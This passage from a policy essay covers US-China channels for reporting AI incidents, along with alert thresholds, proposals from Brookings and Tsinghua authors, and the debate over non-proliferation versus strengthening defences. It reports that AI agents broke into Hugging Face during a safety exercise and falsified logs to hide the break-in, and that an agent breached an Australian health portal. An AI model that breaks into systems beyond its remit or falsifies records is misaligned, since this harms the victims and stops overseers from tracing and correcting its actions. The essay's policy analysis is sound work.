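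A call between the governments would do the most good on the first day. Chinese police could seize the server before the gang wiped it, which the FBI could not do, and nobody in Washington would yet have accused China in public. On the second day, the Americans could still ask who had paid for the server. A denial alone would not help, because a guilty government would also deny involvement. But suppose an innocent Chinese government would hand over convincing payment records half the time, while a guilty one could forge them 5% of the time. If the records arrived, the probability of Chinese guilt would fall from 56% to 11%, and the advisers would drop their plan.

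If no records arrive, the probability rises to 71%. An innocent government might withhold them just to hide how it monitors its own networks, so a call that goes badly can strengthen a false suspicion. By the third day, a call might only gain time, because the gang may have wiped the server and the president may have promised revenge on television.

### Attacks that nobody ordered

A rogue AI agent could start the same chain of events without any human attacker. In July 2026, nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI's models broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a safety exercise, then falsified logs to hide the break-in, according to a Reuters report cited by VOA. Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal in an incident involving Medicare, the country's public health insurance system.

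The break-in at Hugging Face lasted from 11 to 13 July, and the company disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI concluded only on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026). So for a week after the attack ended, OpenAI could not have told the US government what had happened. If the agents had broken into a Chinese ministry instead, Beijing might have traced the attack to an American company while American officials truthfully denied knowing about it. The falsified logs would have looked like a spy agency's attempt to hide its involvement.

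Australia is an American ally and has little reason to think that OpenAI would attack it on purpose. China would find it harder to believe that an attack was an accident, because a government that ordered one could also blame runaway software. The developer's records would be the best evidence, but sharing them would show a rival how the company trains and tests its models.

### From Geneva to Shenzhen

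American and Chinese officials first met to discuss AI risks in Geneva in May 2024. Sullivan, then Biden's national security adviser, says the talks identified critical areas of risk but produced no significant results. Zheng Lefeng, one of the Brookings contributors, blames the lack of results on different views of the threat, different policies and the change of American government. The Biden–Xi statement on nuclear weapons that November took more than a year to negotiate, even though hardly anyone would argue for letting AI launch them, so agreeing on a definition of an AI incident could easily take longer.

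Trump and Xi called for more cooperation on AI when they met in Busan, South Korea, in 2025. At their Beijing summit in May 2026, they agreed to a new round of government talks on AI safety but announced few details (Chow 2026, *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*). Anthropic had announced Mythos Preview a month earlier, and the model's hacking ability had alarmed officials in both countries.

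In September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng talked for about eight hours in New York, partly about how to notify each other of AI incidents, according to The Tribune's *AI rules cannot be a US-China duopoly* (2026). Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that China's Commerce Ministry called this the first AI dialogue under the two countries' trade consultations. Including AI in the trade consultations brings it to senior officials who meet regularly, but a quarrel over tariffs or chips could interrupt the talks.

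Trump and Xi approved the plan in Washington a few days later. The White House announced a channel for communicating about incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which was to meet again by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). On 10 November, Bessent said he also expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026).

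Neither government has put much from the 19 November Shenzhen summit in writing. Xi called for closer coordination against AI safety risks, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). Trump told reporters the next day that he and Xi would create "joint guardrails", but KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) notes that he gave no details. Bessent described an understanding on keeping humans involved in military decisions.

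| | What the governments have announced | What remains undefined |
|---|---|---|
| Dialogue | Talks on the risks and benefits of AI | How much of it will concern rogue actors |
| Incident channel | Direct alerts about serious incidents | What counts as serious, what an alert must contain and how soon a government must send it |
| Joint guardrails | Trump's statement that he and Xi agreed to create some | What they would require, when they would start and whom they would bind |

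It is unclear whether the promised November meeting took place. UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場* reported that the two governments had set it for 27 November, and on 24 November Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still described it as due that month. A short delay would matter less than a failure to define what counts as an incident. Trump and Xi are expected to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December.

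### When to pick up the phone

People often compare the new channel to the hotline that Washington and Moscow set up in 1963. The Tribune points out that both governments then knew what a nuclear incident looked like, whereas there is no agreed definition of an AI incident.

The experts VOA interviewed suggest different thresholds. Paul Triolo thinks one likely trigger is an AI agent gaining unauthorized access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Chan expects the governments to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental AI attack that shuts down a hospital. If the agents that broke into Hugging Face had instead entered a Chinese company's network, the incident would have met Triolo's threshold but perhaps not Chan's.

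A low threshold for alerting the other government gives earlier warning but produces many more alerts. Britain's cyber agency receives about five reports of attacks a day, and few are nationally significant. If Chinese and American officials sent each other five alerts a day, they would soon stop treating them as urgent. Limiting alerts to incidents involving serious harm and to agents that their developers can't stop would keep the number manageable.

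Melanie Sisson of Brookings distinguishes accidents during AI research from deliberate attacks. That distinction is useful after an investigation, but nobody could have made it on the first day in the hospital example, so the channel would need to cover serious attacks whose cause is still unknown. Sisson adds that leaders should hear quickly about any incident that affects systems for controlling nuclear weapons.

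Governments can pass on only the incidents they know about. Triolo says each country would first have to make its large AI companies report serious incidents, and then assign technical staff to the channel. California requires incident reports, but they go to the state, and the federal government would need a reliable way to get them within hours.

The two armed forces already have channels like this, and their record is mixed. Officers discussed crisis communication in Washington on 2 and 3 November and met in Shanghai later that month to discuss safety at sea and in the air, according to Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026). But China suspended the maritime meetings in August 2022, after House Speaker Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan, and they did not resume until April 2024, according to UA.News' *US and China agree on agenda for maritime working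 groups in 2027*. During that break, an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, and China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. An AI channel would be of little use if either government cut it off whenever relations were tense.

### What the Brookings and Tsinghua authors propose

The Brookings essays come from an unofficial dialogue that Brookings and Tsinghua University in Beijing have run since October 2019. Chan proposes that the two countries adopt common safety guidelines, share information about malicious users and set up emergency contacts that officials also use when there is no emergency.

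Common guidelines are meant to prevent security arbitrage, in which criminals switch between American and Chinese models to find the weaker safeguards. If American models refused 95% of requests for help with an attack and an equally capable Chinese model refused none, a criminal willing to switch would get help every time. Raising the American figure to 99% would not stop that criminal, but adding safeguards to the Chinese model might.

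But guidelines on how a model answers would not bind someone who has downloaded its weights and removed the safeguards. For open-weight models, the governments would have to agree on what developers test, and perhaps remove, before publication. Gilad Abiri, the law professor who criticized deregulation in the name of the race, similarly argues in Caixin that the dialogue should next address what developers must do before they release a system. Tencent and Moonshot have already begun limiting the cyber abilities of some models, so the idea would not be entirely new to Chinese companies.

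By sharing information about malicious users, the two governments could find patterns that neither would see alone. A gang might plan an attack with one company's chatbot in San Francisco and write the code with another's in Hangzhou, and each company would see only half. Chan suggests sharing what these users tried to do, examples of their prompts and, where possible, their identities. He notes that the two countries have cooperated to a limited degree against terrorism, cybercrime and drugs. Xi said in Shenzhen that their work against online fraud had produced good results.

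Secrecy is one obstacle. Sharing a prompt that got past a model's safeguards helps people repair them, but it also shows others how to get past them. Information about software flaws is just as sensitive. Since 2021 China has required companies to report newly discovered flaws to the government within 48 hours, and Microsoft has suggested that state hackers benefit from these reports.

Cooperation is also difficult because some malicious users work for governments. Anthropic believes that the group it calls GTG-1002 was spying for the Chinese state. If American officials had sent Beijing the evidence during their investigation, they might have warned the attackers. American agencies also hack foreign computers, and they would be unlikely to explain one of their operations just because China had reported it as a crime.

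A 2015 agreement shows how far cooperation might go despite this. Barack Obama and Xi promised that their governments would not hack to steal trade secrets for commercial gain, and they set up a dialogue on cybercrime with a hotline. The security company FireEye found that Chinese break-ins had fallen sharply by 2016, but the decline had begun in 2014, before the agreement. By late 2018, American officials were accusing China of breaking its promise. The agreement may have helped for a time, but the hotline did not settle the dispute.

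The AI talks also suffer from mistrust. Jeannette Chu, a former American export control official in China, values them because they show where China is going with AI. According to Chow, she asked whether the United States wanted to cut itself off from understanding China's vulnerabilities, "much less how to exploit it". A Chinese official who read that would probably share less. By contrast, *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026) quotes Kuo Yu-jen, a political scientist in Taiwan, who suspects that Xi wants "to keep dragging things out and keep talking".

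Bessent is part of this problem too. He set up the dialogue with He so the two countries could notify each other of threats, according to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*. Yet he blamed a Chinese model for the attacks on French supermarkets, which France attributed to Iranian hackers. If the hospitals in Ohio came under attack, he might be one of the first American officials to speak to Beijing.

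Qi Haotian recommends starting with small, specific measures that don't require political agreement. His examples include matching safeguards to stop AI models from helping with chemical and biological weapons, exchanges between technical experts, and joint discussion of crisis scenarios. Each country could adopt the safeguards on its own and show the other its test results without revealing model weights. Biology also seems a better place to start than hacking, because states often find criminal hackers useful but would gain little from someone who wants to start a pandemic.

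### Limiting access or strengthening defences

An emergency call can help only once an attack is under way. Before that, governments have to decide how much effort to put into keeping dangerous AI from rogue actors and how much into preparing for its misuse.

*Superintelligence Strategy*, by Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, favours non-proliferation for dealing with rogue actors, meaning measures to stop a dangerous technology from spreading. The threats of sabotage it also proposes may deter a government but not a terrorist who expects to die, so it calls on governments to keep the technology from such people. Governments would track advanced AI chips much as they track the materials for nuclear bombs, and developers would protect model weights from theft and build safeguards against misuse. The paper argues that rival powers could cooperate on this because none of them wants terrorists to have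 the technology.

Helen Toner, a Georgetown University researcher and former OpenAI board member, disagrees. In her 2025 essay *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, she argues that building a model with any given ability keeps getting cheaper, so controls would have to reach more and more people.

Rough arithmetic supports her. Researchers at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computing needed to train a language model to a given standard had been halving about every eight months. If a dangerous ability first appeared in a model that took 10²⁶ operations to train, the training would occupy about 8,000 chips for a year, with each sustaining 400 trillion operations a second. After four years of halving at the same rate, about 125 chips would be enough. A government that could at first watch a few dozen companies would then have to watch thousands of companies and universities.

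Toner calls the time between an ability's first appearance and its wide availability an "adaptation buffer", and wants governments to use it to strengthen society's defences. For hacking, that could mean repairing critical software. For biology, it could mean screening DNA orders and detecting outbreaks sooner.

How well this works depends on how long the buffer lasts and what defenders need to do in that time. Open-weight models trail in hacking by four to seven months, which is long enough to repair many programs if someone pays for the work, but too short to improve the ventilation in a country's hospitals. Non-proliferation controls could lengthen the buffer. Extending it from six months to eighteen would give defenders another year, but would make them safer only if they used that time.

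The United States and China would find it easier to cooperate on Toner's approach. A hospital in Shanghai can repair its software without making one in Chicago less safe, and either government can buy masks without trusting the other. But spy agencies sometimes prefer to keep a software flaw secret so they can use it, which would limit how much either government shared.

Tracking chips would be much harder to agree on. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain whether the H20 chip contained a way to track it or shut it down remotely, and Nvidia denied that it did. Even if Washington wanted to track chips to stop terrorists, Beijing would probably assume that the tracking was aimed at China, because Washington has spent four years trying to keep many of those chips out of the country.

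### Why nuclear controls transfer poorly

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang draw partly on the success of nuclear controls. Zheng attributes that success to strict control of materials, rules that made governments responsible for companies and people in their territory, and a shared belief that nuclear terrorism was unacceptable.

Of the methods used in nuclear arms control, controlling materials works least well for AI, because each bomb uses up scarce material, while anyone who has a model's weights can copy them. Chips are more like uranium than weights are, but businesses buy millions of them for ordinary work, and someone who already has the weights needs only a few chips to run the model.

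The other parts could transfer better to AI. Since 2004 a United Nations resolution has required every country to keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons from non-state actors. Zheng wants the UN to clarify what governments must likewise do to prevent the misuse of AI. The two governments could also easily agree to condemn AI-enabled terrorism together, although this would do little to restrain people who already ignore such norms.

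Sullivan adds reasons why AI is harder to negotiate over than nuclear weapons. Nuclear power and nuclear weapons are fairly easy to tell apart, while the same AI model can help with medical research and with killing people. The competing American companies that build AI would also have to take part. And experts disagree about how powerful AI will become, whereas Cold War negotiators broadly knew what a nuclear weapon could do.

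### What other countries want

Zheng doubts that the United States and China can solve the problem alone, because users turned away by both countries can look for a model elsewhere. Other governments have a more immediate objection to leaving it to the two powers. The breach of the Australian health portal involved an American company and an Australian victim, and a hotline between Washington and Beijing would not have helped Australia.

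In September 2026, days before Xi arrived in Washington, 22 political leaders from 20 countries and the European Union signed "A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models". The countries included Germany, Canada, Australia, Kenya, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates. The Tribune reports that the leaders cited the Hugging Face break-in, which the UN's scientific panel on AI said had exposed the "unravelling" of existing safeguards.

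The leaders want companies to publish safety protocols, with mandatory testing and outside review, and governments to report serious incidents to one another. The UN would consider creating a body to set standards, check compliance and convene countries when AI reaches certain levels of ability. The United States and China did not sign, nor did Britain, India, Japan or South Korea.

The proposed body resembles the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose mandatory inspections apply mainly to countries without nuclear weapons. The United States and China, as recognized nuclear powers, choose which of their civilian sites to open to the agency. A similar exemption for AI would free the two countries that build almost all frontier models from mandatory inspections.

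Without the United States or China, the signatories could still share incident reports with each other and require tests of any model that a company sells to their citizens. American and Chinese developers would have to accept the tests or lose those customers. But the signatories could not inspect a laboratory in either country without its government's permission.
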